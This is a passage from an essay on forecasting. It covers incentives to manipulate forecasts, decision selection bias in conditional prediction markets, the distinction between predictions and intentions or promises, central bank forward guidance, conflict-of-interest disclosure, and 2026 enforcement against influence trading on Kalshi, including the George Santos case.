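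Coarse options can bring the manipulation back. Hudson's example is a professor who asks which restaurant to go to but not what to order. A forecaster can get him to order something cheap by predicting that he won't enjoy the food. Listing every dish in town as a separate option would solve this, but there would be very many options. The professor can instead divide the list in half, ask which half holds the better choice, and repeat, which takes ten comparisons for 1,024 dishes.

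Hudson tested the scheme on small neural networks in an artificial setting with eight actions and eight outcomes. Training took into account how each prediction would affect a simulated client's choice, which creates the incentive to manipulate. Networks trained on their own scores became more accurate about whichever action the client took but much less accurate about the rest, and the client's results stopped improving early. With the zero-sum payment, accuracy improved across all the actions and the client's results kept rising. The zero-sum payment also trained manipulation out of networks that had already learned it. One version, which generated two different predictions from the same network, did this faster than removing the incentive to manipulate. The forecasters in these experiments didn't know the true probabilities, which offers some reassurance that the scheme can work without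 that knowledge, but nobody has shown that the result carries over to real decisions.

### Whether prices reveal effects

Most proposals for paying forecasters assume that they all have the same knowledge. But people set up markets because knowledge is scattered, and there is a separate dispute about what the prices mean in that case. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022) that a conditional price estimates P(Y | A), while the decision requires P(Y | do(A)).

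A later post, *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, describes a hypothetical case in which Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, is considering whether to fire Elon Musk and consults markets on the share price under each choice. Traders think a new chief executive would be slightly better than Musk, but they have also heard a rumour that Denholm wants to ruin him. If she fires him, the rumour is probably true, and she may go on to damage the company to destroy his wealth. Traders therefore expect a lower price if she fires him, even though firing him would raise it. Denholm's motives are a confounder here, as the weather was in the drought records.

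She could remove her motives from the question by promising to do whatever the prices favour. Dynomight's strongest argument is that the prices could still favour the worse option. Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and otherwise always lands tails. People trade a contract on each coin that pays $1 for heads. When the markets close, someone flips the coin with the higher price and cancels the other market. Coin A is the better bet, yet a trader should pay more for coin B if she thinks others may find out which kind it is before the markets close. If they discover that it always lands heads, its price rises, it gets flipped and the trader receives $1. If they discover that it always lands tails, its price collapses, its market is cancelled and she gets her money back.

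The effect can be very large. If everybody were sure to learn the truth about coin B before the close and trade on it, a contract on coin B could never lose, so it would be worth almost $1. If the wrong coin still finished higher one time in ten, the contract would be worth 0.531 / 0.572, or about 93 cents.

Dynomight also offers a proof that no payout formula can fix this. Suppose two traders both think there is an even chance that the market finishes above its threshold, and that if it does, the coin has a 70% chance of landing heads. If the market finishes below, one trader thinks the chance of heads is 10% and the other thinks it is 40%. Their overall estimates are therefore 40% and 55%, but if the market refunds everyone when it finishes below the threshold, any formula gives them the same incentive to bid the same amount. A reader found a gap in the proof's original assumptions, which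 Dynomight corrected. Another reader replied that the two-coin case has a second market for the other branch, and that a client only needs the better option to have the higher price, even if neither price matches anyone's overall belief. That seems right, which makes the two-coin example a more important argument than the proof.

A commenter called So8res objected to the coin example, arguing that bidding above your true belief makes sense only while somebody else will decide whether the contract takes effect. Suppose a trader thinks a coin has a 40% chance of heads and, with five minutes to go, accidentally pushes its price from 40 to 51 cents, just over the threshold. She should sell, rather than conclude that someone must have discovered a bias towards heads. On this view, early prices may be badly wrong, but nobody will push an option into first place at the end unless they believe in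 it. Dynomight accepted this for a trader who knows she is the last to bid, but worried that everyone would then wait until the last moment.

Bolton Bailey ran a real experiment with the two coins. Coin A had a 60% chance of landing heads, and coin B had a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads. Twenty-four hours before the markets closed, he revealed whether B was such a coin. Hanson, drawing on Dynomight's account, reports that traders priced B far above A before the reveal, as Dynomight had predicted, though everyone knew that A was more likely to land heads. By the close, prices matched the coins' real chances.

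The result supports both sides. Flipping coin B on the basis of the early prices would have been a small mistake, but waiting for the closing prices before choosing would give heads with probability 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60 = 0.836, far better than committing to either coin in advance. Coin B's high early price was a fairly good estimate of its chance of landing heads in the cases where someone would flip it.

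Dynomight then described a version in which the error lasts until the close. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the markets close at once and a 1 in 30 chance that everyone learns the truth about coin B, so the close comes first half the time. If coin B leads until then, its fair price is 0.59 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59), or 74 cents, and an early close leads to flipping the worse coin. That lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but the same calculation gives a price of 62 cents for a trick coin with a 45% chance of always landing heads. That coin would still beat the 60% coin, and a trader who pushed it into the lead at 62 cents would break even. So8res's argument doesn't help, because the trader can't tell whether the decision will come before or after the news.

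Hanson concedes that both cases produce badly biased prices. He calls the problem "decision selection bias" and says he has discussed it since 1999. It arises when traders set prices, then new information appears, and then someone uses it to decide. To avoid that sequence, *Decision Selection Bias* recommends letting people with inside information trade, announcing a clear moment of decision, and paying for fresh information just before it. For a decision that could come at any time, Hanson proposes a new market before each possible moment, with "wait" as one of the options. In the two-coin case, traders who knew that someone would flip a coin immediately would have no reason to pay more than 59 cents for coin B.

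Dynomight and Hanson disagree less than the titles of their posts suggest. Dynomight thinks conditional markets are worth having if people treat the prices like any other observational statistics, and Hanson agrees that prices are misleading when the decision-maker knows something that traders don't. They disagree about how often an organisation can rule that out. Doing so looks feasible for a routine vote on a fixed date. But a board deciding whether to fire its chief executive usually has information that it can't let anyone trade on, and it may act whenever the next scandal breaks.

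FutureSearch, a company that makes AI forecasting tools, reports the same problem in forecasts made without a market. Its 2026 blog post calls one conditional forecast by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 "worse than useless" to a decision-maker because it rested mainly on a correlation. FutureSearch has a commercial interest in this problem because it sells a solution. Relying on a correlation is also not a mistake when the forecaster is answering the question as worded.

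Random choice would solve this problem for markets too. Hanson once suggested rolling two dice and, if both show a one, tossing a coin to decide whether to change the policy. Traders who bet only on that case can infer nothing from the decision, so their prices estimate the effects of the policy change. But they get their money back 35 times out of 36, so they would need stakes about 36 times larger to make their research worthwhile. Chen and colleagues build the same multiplication into their scores.

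Hanson's less harmful proposal is to randomly reject about 5% of the changes the market would otherwise have approved, since failing to make a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. A commenter asks whether the contracts would also have to be limited to those random rejections. They probably would, unless traders already knew the change was going to pass, because otherwise most rejections would still follow bad news about the proposal. Even then, as Hanson says, the method improves only the estimate for leaving things as they are, so the estimate for making the change could still be biased.

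## Forecasting an outcome versus endorsing it

A trader who pays 70p for an editor contract thinks the report will probably come out on time if the director hires an editor. She may not care whether it does, and she hasn't agreed to help. But when the manager tells a meeting "The report will come out by 30 June", her colleagues could take this as a prediction, an intention, a promise or an endorsement, meaning that she accepts or backs that outcome.

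| Statement | What it rests on | What failure amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Evidence about what is likely | Error: her probability was wrong |
| Intention | Her reasons for getting the report out | A change of mind, or a failure to follow through |
| Promise | An undertaking that someone else may rely on | A breach, which wrongs that person |
| Endorsement | Her judgement that the outcome is good, or at least acceptable | Regret: she no longer thinks she should have backed it |

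The report can fail even if it's on time. If it comes out on 29 June full of mistakes, she predicted correctly and kept her promise, but she may regret backing the date. If she gave the date a 70% chance, one late report doesn't show that she made an error, because she had allowed a 30% chance of missing it.

Changing one's mind is often harmless too. Bruxvoort (2023), in *Resolution and Resolve*, distinguishes intentions that a person can revise on a whim from resolutions that the person can't rationally drop so easily. The manager can move a meeting because she feels like it. But if she has resolved to stop working at weekends, feeling like working on Saturday doesn't justify dropping the resolution, since she made it to deal with that feeling.

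A person can make any one of the four statements without making the others. An analyst who predicts 1,600 road deaths next year does not endorse them, and a party member can back a candidate he expects to lose. The manager may fully intend to publish in June and refuse to promise it because the printer is unreliable.

### Reasons to expect and reasons to act

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe began her 1957 book *Intention* with the difference between predicting one's own action and expressing an intention. In one of her examples, someone says "I am going to fail in this exam", and a friend replies that he surely isn't that bad at the subject. The friend has misunderstood, because the speaker was stating his plan to fail on purpose, not estimating his chances.

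The same words can express a forecast or an endorsement, so the difference has to come from the reasons behind them. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Agency and Evidence*, quote Anscombe's view that the reasons for an intention suggest "what it would be good to make happen with a view to an objective", not what is probable. If a colleague asks the manager why she thinks the report will be out by June, she might answer that the last four came out on time, which is evidence for a prediction. Or she might answer that there is a conference in July and she wants copies to hand out. That gives her a reason to publish by June, but it doesn't make the printer any more likely to deliver on time.

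Anscombe also compared a man's shopping list with the notes of a detective who follows him round the shops. If the man lists butter but buys margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping, and it would be absurd to correct it by changing the list. If the detective writes down butter when the man buys margarine, the mistake is in the notes. The manager who said June but published in August is like the detective if she was predicting, and she should revise how she forecasts. If she was stating an intention, she is like the shopper, and any fault lies in what she did between the two dates.

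### The marathon

A person who makes a difficult decision usually has evidence that she may not carry it out. Marušić and Schwenkler ask how she can take this evidence seriously without turning her decision into an estimate of what she will do. (Whether she can have a credence about her choice at the moment of choosing is the separate dispute between Levi and Hájek.)

In Marušić and Schwenkler's example, you are thinking of running a marathon that assigns its places by lottery. Your chance of getting a place is 80%. If you get one and nothing outside your control goes wrong, your chance of running is also 80%. A well-informed bookie would offer the same odds on each, and would put the chance that you both get a place and run at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. But they think you can't treat the two risks alike, because you can decide to run on the condition that you get a place, but not on the condition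 that you run.

On their view, you should still consider the second risk when deciding whether the project is worth the effort and how to go about it. You can respond to evidence that you might fail by adjusting your plan. If you train better in company, you can join a group, even though it means paying for a gym. If you are likely to lose heart in the last week, you can spend it watching films about runners. If you tend to hurt your ankle playing basketball, you can stop playing until after the race.

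They think the mistake would be to go on and conclude "I will run the marathon, though there is a 20% chance that I won't", which they find incoherent. They contrast this with someone forecasting whether a politician will enter a race, who treats her decision as a fact to discover and so needs enough evidence for his conclusion. Your own conclusion that you will run is supposed to settle whether you will, and they think it can be reasonable with less evidence than he would need.

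A decision can still have conditions, such as not running if your ankle is injured on the day or there is an emergency at home. But Marušić and Schwenkler don't let you add "unless I no longer feel like it". Merely wanting to stay in bed, unlike an injured ankle, gives you no reason to stay at home. Someone who adds that condition has only decided to start training and see how it goes.

They make one large concession to the evidence. The 20% risk can prevent you from knowing that you will run, even though you have decided to and believe that you will. Similarly, if you do a long sum correctly but then learn that people like you often get such sums wrong, you no longer know the answer.

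This concession matters to anyone else who relies on you. A friend who wants to book a hotel for the race weekend needs the 64%, and he would be right to feel misled if you told him only "I will run". It is also hard to see how you could choose between training methods without comparing your chances under each. Marušić and Schwenkler's runner makes that comparison without numbers when she reasons that she will do much better in a group than alone. Their argument seems stronger as advice about how to use the 20% estimate than as a reason not to form it.

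*Deliberation and prediction* (Vavova) uses a similar pair of cases with worse odds. In one, you have kept about 30% of your past exercise resolutions. In the other, you always keep them, but you have a 30% chance of winning a place. Vavova accepts that you can bet on yourself as a bookie would, but argues that if you reason this way while deciding, you treat something that is up to you as if it weren't, and may cause yourself to fail.

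The point matters more when the stakes are higher. Vavova cites an estimate that women held only 16.6% of full-time university jobs in philosophy. A student who reads this purely as a forecast may give up, while one who reads it as evidence of difficulty may look for a mentor and a support group. Both take the figure seriously, but by seeking help the second may make it a less accurate guide to her own chances.

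Vavova suggests two ways of putting this into numbers. You might be more confident of success than your 30% record supports, or you might accept 30% as the best estimate but hold it less firmly. The first would lose you money, since if you keep three resolutions in ten and bet on yourself at even money, you will lose seven bets in ten. The second seems safer, because your record comes from resolutions you made under other plans and so is weaker evidence about a plan you haven't tried. This is just the ordinary reason for discounting old data, and the bookie should discount it too if he knows about the new plan.

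### Whether a resolution or a promise must fit the evidence

In *Hope*, Rioux describes the puzzle as a conflict between two claims. One is that you may rationally believe something only if your evidence supports it. The other is that a decision is serious only if you believe you will carry it out. Together, they imply that a smoker with a long history of failed attempts can't rationally and sincerely resolve to quit.

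This strict view has some plausibility, since someone who says "I've decided to quit, but I probably won't" sounds undecided. But it would make many of the resolutions that people most need to make insincere or irrational, because people rarely need to resolve to do what they find easy. Rioux regards this consequence as a reason to give up one of the two claims.

Marušić and Schwenkler give up the first when the belief is about something that is up to you. Rioux gives up the second and argues that a serious decision can rest on hope. In her example, Betsy has a poor record with exercise but has decided to run a marathon. She tries different training plans, finds a running partner and hires an expensive coach. She tells people that she isn't confident she will succeed but doesn't believe she will fail either. She hopes to run the marathon, and thinking of success as a real possibility helps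 her find ways to achieve it.

Both sides want to rule out the excuse of a smoker who concludes from his record that he would probably fail, and so doesn't try to quit. Rioux's solution suits forecasting better because it lets Betsy give a bookie an honest number and still train, without either undermining the other. Marušić and Schwenkler would have to say that she either lacks resolve or believes something that contradicts her number. They could reply that a person who only hopes to run may hesitate to pay for the coach, so hope is too weak to plan on. But Betsy does pay for the coach.

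The case for demanding evidence is much stronger when the statement is a promise. Marušić (2013), in *Promising against the Evidence*, defends promises that the promiser has good reason to think she may break, provided that keeping them is up to her. In his main example, a woman promises to wait for her partner, who is leaving to fight overseas, although she knows that people often break such promises. D'Cruz and Kalef (2015), in *Promising to Try*, answer that a promise invites someone else to rely on it, so a responsible person promises only to try if the evidence shows a significant chance of failure.

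Promising to try can sound evasive, and D'Cruz and Kalef agree that it sometimes is. A car salesman who promises to "try" to hold a car until Monday is telling the customer to hurry, because he needs no great willpower to refuse other buyers. But a friend with an unreliable car helps you by promising only to try to meet your train, since you can then look up the number of a taxi. A piano student can also honestly promise only to try to practise three hours a day, even though the obstacle is her own willpower.

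The disagreement is sharpest over Professor Procrastinate, who is wondering whether to promise a book review despite his dismal record. Marušić thinks the professor may promise if his plan for writing the review takes that record into account and makes success credible. D'Cruz and Kalef think the plan must also be good enough to outweigh the record. If the review never arrives, an editor who made no other arrangements could fairly blame the professor for promising, however important he thought the review was.

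D'Cruz and Kalef don't demand the same of someone who is only making a decision. The woman whose partner is leaving may even do well to keep her mind off the statistics while she decides whether to wait, in case they weaken her resolve. She may not do this when she promises, because he will rely on her. (They accept an exception for a child who will jump from a burning building only if you promise to catch her.)

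Their disagreement with Marušić may affect fewer promises than it seems to. *The Promising Puzzle* also finds it morally problematic to promise against the evidence, but argues that our evidence often supports the belief that we will do what many others have failed to do. The woman may know things about her relationship that the statistics leave out. But, as D'Cruz and Kalef warn, people who think they are exceptions are often thinking wishfully.

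### Whether forecasts are endorsements

Nottingham claims that we should view forecasts in general, not just those about the speaker's own conduct, as commitments or endorsements. The argument is that a person who can raise or lower the chance of an event, but leaves it at 60%, must be content with 60%.

What a person reveals by leaving a probability alone depends on what she would have to give up to change it. Suppose an action would require a sacrifice worth c to her and would raise the chance of a good outcome by d. Taking the action is worthwhile if she values the outcome at more than c/d. If she knowingly declines, and we assume she is weighing the sacrifice against the benefit sensibly, she shows that she values the outcome at less than that.

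Suppose a caretaker in an empty building, standing beside the valve that would drain its pipes, says there is an 80% chance that they will burst tonight. Closing the valve is part of his job, takes one minute and would remove the risk. If he walks away, intact pipes are worth less to him than 1/0.8 = 1.25 minutes of his time. Nottingham's claim is convincing here, because the caretaker has nearly chosen the burst pipes. He may have meant "80%" as a neutral forecast, but it assumed he would leave the valve open, and he was free to close it.

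Even so, he endorses the risk by walking away, not by stating the number. A second caretaker who walked away without saying anything would have accepted the same risk, but given no warning to anyone who might have closed the valve for him.

In other cases the same calculation reveals very little:

- **No control.** A doctor tells a patient with an untreatable illness that she has a 10% chance of living two years. Nothing he could do would change this, so d is zero and there is no limit to how much he may want her to live.
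- **Too high a cost.** The publishing manager won't suspend all her other work to make publication more likely. This shows only that publication is worth less to her than about 267, the value at which that plan would pay. She may still want it badly.
- **Many people.** A driver expects a traffic jam on Friday. If he stayed at home he would lose £100 in pay and lower the chance of a jam by perhaps one in 100,000. He would have to value a clear road at £10 million for this to be worthwhile.

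The driver's case changes if one body can act for everybody. A city council that could prevent the jam by moving its roadworks to Sunday is in much the same position as the caretaker. It would be reasonable to hold the council responsible for the jam because it didn't move the roadworks, but odd to do so because it published a forecast.

Whether letting a predicted outcome happen counts as endorsing it depends on whether the forecaster is allowed to prevent it, as well as on how difficult that would be. An election official who expects a candidate he despises to win might be able to alter the count easily and without anyone noticing. He doesn't endorse her victory by leaving the ballots alone, although he may well endorse letting the voters decide.

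Nottingham allows for some of this, since a forecaster may explain that she could make a large difference but is focusing on something else. She has accepted a risk because she has other priorities, and "endorsement" is a misleading word for that. Using the word may also discourage honest warnings. If people hear "80% chance of burst pipes" as approval, a caretaker who hasn't yet found the valve has a reason to say 20%, or to keep quiet.

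"Commitment" fits somewhat better, at least for forecasts of one's own projects. When the manager says 70%, she assumes she will hire an editor. If she later decides not to and doesn't tell the director, she has misled him, even though she never promised to hire anyone.

### Forecasts by central banks

A central bank has much more control over what it forecasts than most forecasters do. It forecasts inflation, usually has a target for it, and sets the interest rate that is supposed to keep inflation at that target. Its forecast therefore has to assume some plan for the interest rate, and there are three common choices. The figures below are for an invented bank with a 2% inflation target and a 4% interest rate.

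| Assumed path of the interest rate | Forecast of inflation in two years |
|---|---|
| Constant at 4% | 2.6% |
| Rises to 5%, as financial markets expect | 1.8% |
| Rises to 4.75%, as the bank itself plans | 2.0% |

All three forecasts can be correct on the same day. The bank is about to raise the rate because its constant-rate forecast is 2.6%. Raising the rate is effective and permissible, and the bank is going to do it, so the constant-rate forecast is close to the opposite of an endorsement. Someone who reads only that the bank forecasts 2.6% may wrongly conclude that it has given up on its target.

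The market-based forecast is less straightforward because traders are trying to guess what the bank will do. When they see a forecast of 1.8%, they may work out that raising interest rates to 5% would push inflation below the target, and so expect a smaller rise. The rate path the bank assumed is then out of date, partly because the bank published its forecast.

A central bank that publishes its own interest-rate path, as New Zealand's began doing in 1997 and Norway's in 2005, avoids this difficulty. But readers then learn little from its inflation forecast about whether it will reach the target, since a bank is unlikely to announce a plan that it expects to fail. They learn more from the interest-rate path, which shows what the bank intends to do. The public may mistake this intention for a promise, and accuse the bank of breaking it when the bank has only responded to new information.

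### Delphic and Odyssean guidance

Statements by the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had the same ambiguity. In August 2011, with its rate close to zero, the committee announced that it expected to keep the rate exceptionally low until at least mid-2013. In January 2012 it extended this to at least late 2014.

*Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes two ways of reading such a statement. Delphic guidance, named after the oracle at Delphi, forecasts the economy and the bank's likely response to it. Odyssean guidance publicly commits the bank to a future action. It is named after Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't follow the Sirens.

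A commitment can be useful when the bank can't lower its rate any further. If people believe that it will keep the rate at zero even after the economy recovers, they expect a boom later and spend more now. But once the recovery arrives, the promise has already increased spending, and the bank would rather raise the rate to control inflation. People who foresee this won't believe the promise. The bank has no way to bind itself, and Campbell and colleagues say it has to rely on its reputation.

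Suppose there is a 30% chance that the economy recovers early. A bank that only forecast a rate near zero until late 2014 will raise its rate if that happens, so the chance that the rate stays near zero until then is 70%. A bank that committed to the same rate, and keeps its word, will leave it near zero either way. The two banks act differently only if the economy recovers early. The Federal Reserve kept its rate near zero until December 2015, but recovery was slow, so this doesn't show which kind of bank it was.

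Campbell and colleagues ran a more revealing test by examining how other forecasters reacted. They measured the surprise in each announcement by the change that day in the prices of contracts on future interest rates. Earlier research had found that two factors, a surprise about the current rate and a surprise about its future path, explained more than 90% of these price changes. Campbell and colleagues then compared the surprises with revisions to the Blue Chip survey, which averages professional forecasters' predictions.

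If people learn only that the bank has become stricter from an announcement of higher future rates, they should expect more unemployment and lower inflation. But between February 1994 and June 2007, after a surprise increase in expected future rates, the forecasters lowered their unemployment forecasts for the next three quarters and raised their inflation forecasts. Every statistically significant response went in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Campbell and colleagues concluded that forecasters had taken the announcements as news that the economy was stronger than they had thought, which makes the guidance at least partly Delphic. Their estimates for the period after the financial crisis were too imprecise to support a firm conclusion.

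They also used data from 1996 to 2007 to fit a simple rule that sets the interest rate according to the state of the economy. The rate that markets expected a year ahead usually differed from the rule by only about 0.09 percentage points (one standard deviation). When the committee departed from the rule, it revealed about 40% of the departure one quarter in advance and another 40% before that. The committee was evidently good at communicating its plans, but, as the paper points out, a bank that merely behaves predictably looks the same in these data as one that has committed itself.

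Campbell, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes Since the Financial Crisis*, returned to the question with direct measures of what the committee knew and the public didn't. They attributed the odd reactions almost entirely to Delphic guidance, but much of the movement in interest-rate contracts remained unexplained, so some of the guidance may have been Odyssean. Michael Bauer and Eric Swanson argued in 2023 that the forecasters may not have been learning from the committee at all. Good economic news before a meeting could have led forecasters to revise their figures and the committee to raise rates by more than traders expected. If they are right, the odd reactions are weaker evidence for the Delphic reading, but they still aren't evidence of commitment.

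Charles Evans, who co-wrote the 2012 paper, had proposed a way to limit the risk of a commitment. The committee would keep its rate near zero until unemployment fell below 7% or expected inflation rose above 3%. From this rule, unlike from "late 2014", people can work out what the bank will do if the economy recovers early, which is when a forecast and a promise differ. The committee adopted a version of the rule in December 2012 and dropped its numerical thresholds in March 2014.

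In January 2012 the committee had also started publishing its members' individual forecasts of the interest rate. Each member forecast the economy under the policy he or she considered appropriate, so a member who expected to be outvoted was forecasting the results of a policy the committee probably wouldn't follow. Readers who averaged the interest rate forecasts and called the result the Federal Reserve's plan were mistaking personal recommendations for what the committee jointly intended.

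### The Bank of England in 2026

The Bank of England normally takes its interest-rate assumption from the markets. Former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke reviewed the Bank's forecasting in 2024. He advised it to give less prominence to the central forecast that uses market rates and to add scenarios, according to investingLive's *BoE Gov. Bailey committed to acting on Bernake's recommendations* (2024).

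Events in 2026 pushed the Bank further in that direction. In its February *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), the Bank of England expected inflation to fall back to around the 2% target from April because of developments in energy prices. Then conflict in the Middle East made energy prices highly uncertain. The April report had three scenarios and, as Taylor (2026) said in his speech *Central reservations*, nothing that could be called a central forecast.

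The Bank of England explained in April that its policy couldn't influence energy prices, but that it would set policy so that the economy adjusted to them in a way consistent with its inflation target. The Bank doesn't endorse a jump in oil prices by forecasting one, but it can fairly be asked to defend whatever inflation remains two or three years later, when its interest rate has had time to take effect.

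By July the Bank of England had brought back its central projection, alongside two scenarios. It took its assumed interest rates from market prices over the 15 working days to 20 July. LiveSquawk's *Special BoE holds rates as hawks gain another member* reported that the projection had inflation peaking at 2.9% in the third quarter, easing to 2.6% a year later and eventually falling below 2%. It also noted that the projection assumed a rise in the Bank's interest rate because traders expected one. But the Bank's committee had just voted 6–3 to leave the rate at 3.75%.

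The projection is a forecast of inflation if the Bank's rate follows the path that traders expected. It does not mean that the Bank plans to raise its rate and let inflation fall below the target. If anything, projected inflation below 2% suggests that this path was higher than the target required, although the three members who wanted an immediate rise may have put more weight on risks outside the central projection.

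The assumed path also affects how to judge the projection afterwards. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) repeats Bernanke's advice that staff should highlight significant errors, particularly those that didn't come from unexpected changes in the standard assumptions. Suppose the Bank raises its rate by less than traders expected in July, and inflation settles at 2%. The July projection will have been too low, but the Bank's economists may have made no mistake, because they were forecasting inflation under a rate path that the Bank didn't follow.

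## Disclosing influence, and barring forecasters who have it

The Bank of England says which interest rates its projection assumes, so a careful reader won't mistake the projection for a plan. Nottingham wants forecasters in general to be similarly open, by saying how far their own actions could change the probability they give and whether they intend to act. One wording Nottingham suggests is "the elasticity to me acting would be very low".

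"Elasticity" isn't quite the right word. Economists use it for a ratio of percentage changes, such as the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. A reader of forecasts needs the change in the probability itself, in percentage points, and needs it for a particular action. The publishing manager's disclosure could look like this:

| Item | The manager's entry |
|---|---|
| Plan assumed | Carry on as now (0.40 chance of publication by 30 June) |
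| Actions available, and the change from each | Hire an editor (+0.30), suspend all other work (+0.45), withhold her own chapter (−0.35) |
| Preferred outcome | Publication by 30 June |
| Intended action | Hire an editor |

She might say aloud, "It's 40% if I carry on as now. Hiring an editor would add 30 points, and dropping my other work would add 45. Withholding my chapter would take off 35. I want it out on time, and I'm going to hire the editor." Her colleague can work out that he should expect 70%. A meteorologist would only need to say that nothing she does affects the rain.

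The changes only make sense relative to the plan they start from. If the manager had assumed the editor and announced 0.70, switching to full-time work on the report would add only 0.15, and withholding her chapter would subtract 0.65. A reader who saw "+0.45" in one memo and "+0.15" in another might think that her influence had shrunk. The changes also can't be added together, since 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.45 is 1.15, and a probability can't exceed 1.

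She would most like to leave out the −0.35, because disclosing it during an argument about her pay would sound like a threat. But the director can learn from it how much the report depends on one chapter. He can then ask for that chapter in April, after which she can no longer hold it back.

### How people respond to disclosed interests

None of this is useful if readers ignore the disclosure, or if making it changes how forecasters behave. Psychologists have studied both problems with advisers who have a conflict of interest. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had students guess the value of the coins in several jars. The guessers saw each jar briefly and from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. Each of them also received a suggestion from an adviser who had been able to look more closely. Some advisers earned more when the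 guess was accurate and others when it was high, and only some of the guessers whose advisers wanted a high guess knew about it. To the nearest dollar, the averages were:

| What the adviser was paid for | Advice | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16 | $14 |
| A high guess, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
| A high guess, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

Guessers who knew about the conflict marked the advice down by about $6 instead of $3. But their advisers had raised the advice by $4, so the guesses still went up. With disclosure, guessers earned less and advisers earned more.

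Cain and his colleagues offered two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the listener to discount what they say. They may also feel that a listener who has had fair warning can look after himself. In a second paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same three researchers found support for both explanations and found a partial remedy. People discounted biased advice more adequately when they saw it alongside unbiased advice.

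Later studies don't all show the harm found in the coin experiment. In an experiment on advisers whose interests were sometimes disclosed, Ismayilov and Potters (2013) found that disclosure neither hurt nor helped. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found that advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict of interest tended to avoid one if they would have to disclose it. In a randomised trial at a medical journal, John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) found that peer reviewers gave papers almost the same ratings whether or not they were shown the authors' financial interests. There isn't much sign, though, that readers make good use of these disclosures.

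The manager's disclosure should be more useful than the advisers' because she gives figures and names an action the director can check, since he will see whether an editor turns up. The advisers couldn't change the coins, so a guesser who learned about their pay knew which way their advice would lean, but not how far. None of these experiments tested a disclosure like the manager's.

It still has a weakness, as the coin experiment suggests. If the manager wants the director to pay for the editor, she might claim that an editor would add 45 points, and she may feel freer to exaggerate because she has told him she wants the report out on time. The director could use the remedy from the 2011 paper and ask someone with no stake in the report to fill in the same table. Disclosure seems useful for showing readers which plan an honest forecaster has assumed, but not for protecting them from a forecaster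 who is trying to mislead them.

### Exchanges that ban influence altogether

A prediction market can't easily attach a disclosure to its forecast, because the price combines everybody's trades. Someone who reads "62 cents" can't see that one of the buyers was the candidate. The exchanges have mostly chosen to bar people who can influence the outcome.

Kalshi, a US exchange for contracts on future events, has such a ban in its Rule 5.17(z), quoted in *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading in State of the Union* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Akin. The rule bars trading on an event by anyone who makes the decision behind it or has any influence on it, "no matter the scale and importance of the influence". Read literally, it would stop every voter in a district from trading on that district's election, and the publishing manager, her contributors and the printer from trading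 on the report. Kalshi's published cases concern people with far more influence than that.

Several of these people were candidates. In May 2025, videos appeared on social media that seemed to show a candidate for governor of California trading on his own race. Kalshi's compliance staff contacted him the same day, according to the announcement reproduced in Mondo Visione's *CFTC Enforcement Division Issues Prediction Markets Advisory* (2026). Kalshi made him give up $246.36, fined him $2,000 and suspended him for five years. A candidate in Virginia's Democratic primary for the US Senate also received a five-year suspension, with a penalty of $6,229.30.

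Laurie Buckhout, the Republican candidate in North Carolina's 1st Congressional District, bought less than $1,000 of contracts on her own candidacy. Her settlement in August 2026 cost her $2,589.96 and banned her for three years, according to Public Radio East's *Republican congressional candidate suspended from prediction market platform* (2026). "I bet on myself. Literally," she said, and called it a dumb mistake. Her opponent described it as "trading on insider information", but the violation Kalshi found was that she had influence over the race.

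The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that regulates these exchanges, publicised the California case in an advisory on 25 February 2026. The advisory's second case concerned an editor for a YouTube channel who had traded contracts about the channel's videos. According to Gibson Dunn's *The CFTC Advises Prediction Market Users* (2026), the agency warned that a trade may break exchange rules, or amount to fraud or something like insider trading under federal law, if the trader has influence over the event or uses confidential information in breach of a duty to keep it secret. On 23 March, Polymarket, Kalshi's main rival, adopted its own rule against trading by people who can influence the result.

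We can learn little from these cases about how common such trading is. The California candidate seems to have appeared on video doing it. Someone who trades through a friend and keeps quiet is much less likely to appear in a disciplinary notice.

### George Santos and the State of the Union

The CFTC's case against George Santos, a former congressman, went further than a breach of exchange rules. Kalshi had listed a contract on whether he would attend the president's State of the Union address on 24 February 2026. Akin sets out what the CFTC's order says he did:

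| Date | What Santos said in public | What he traded |
|---|---|---|
| 12–22 February | | Bought Yes contracts |
| 22 February | Asked on X which suit he should wear to the address | Sold all his Yes contracts after the price rose |
| 23 February | Called his journey a nightmare and suggested that weather might cancel the address | |
| 23 February, hours later | Posted a video insisting that he would attend | Began buying No about 40 minutes later |
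| 24 February | Posted that he was watching from an airport | Sold his No contracts after the price rose |

Santos made most of his money from changes in the contract's price, so it didn't depend on how the contract settled. Someone who persuades traders that he is coming can buy No cheaply and sell it at a profit once others learn that he isn't. Santos's posts moved the forecast of his attendance back and forth, and he profited each time. This is a different offence from staying home to win a bet, though his control over the event helped, because people believed what he said about his own travel.

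The CFTC announced a settlement with Santos on 31 July. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2026) gives the legal basis as Section 6(c)(1) of the Commodity Exchange Act and parts of Regulation 180.1, which prohibit intentional or reckless manipulative schemes and fraud in connection with these contracts. The order said that Santos "controlled" the event underlying the contract, and found that he had made misleading statements and omitted important facts to move the price. The Block's *Former Rep. George Santos agrees to pay $35,000 in CFTC settlement* (2026) quotes the agency's view that he acted "willfully or, at the very least, recklessly".

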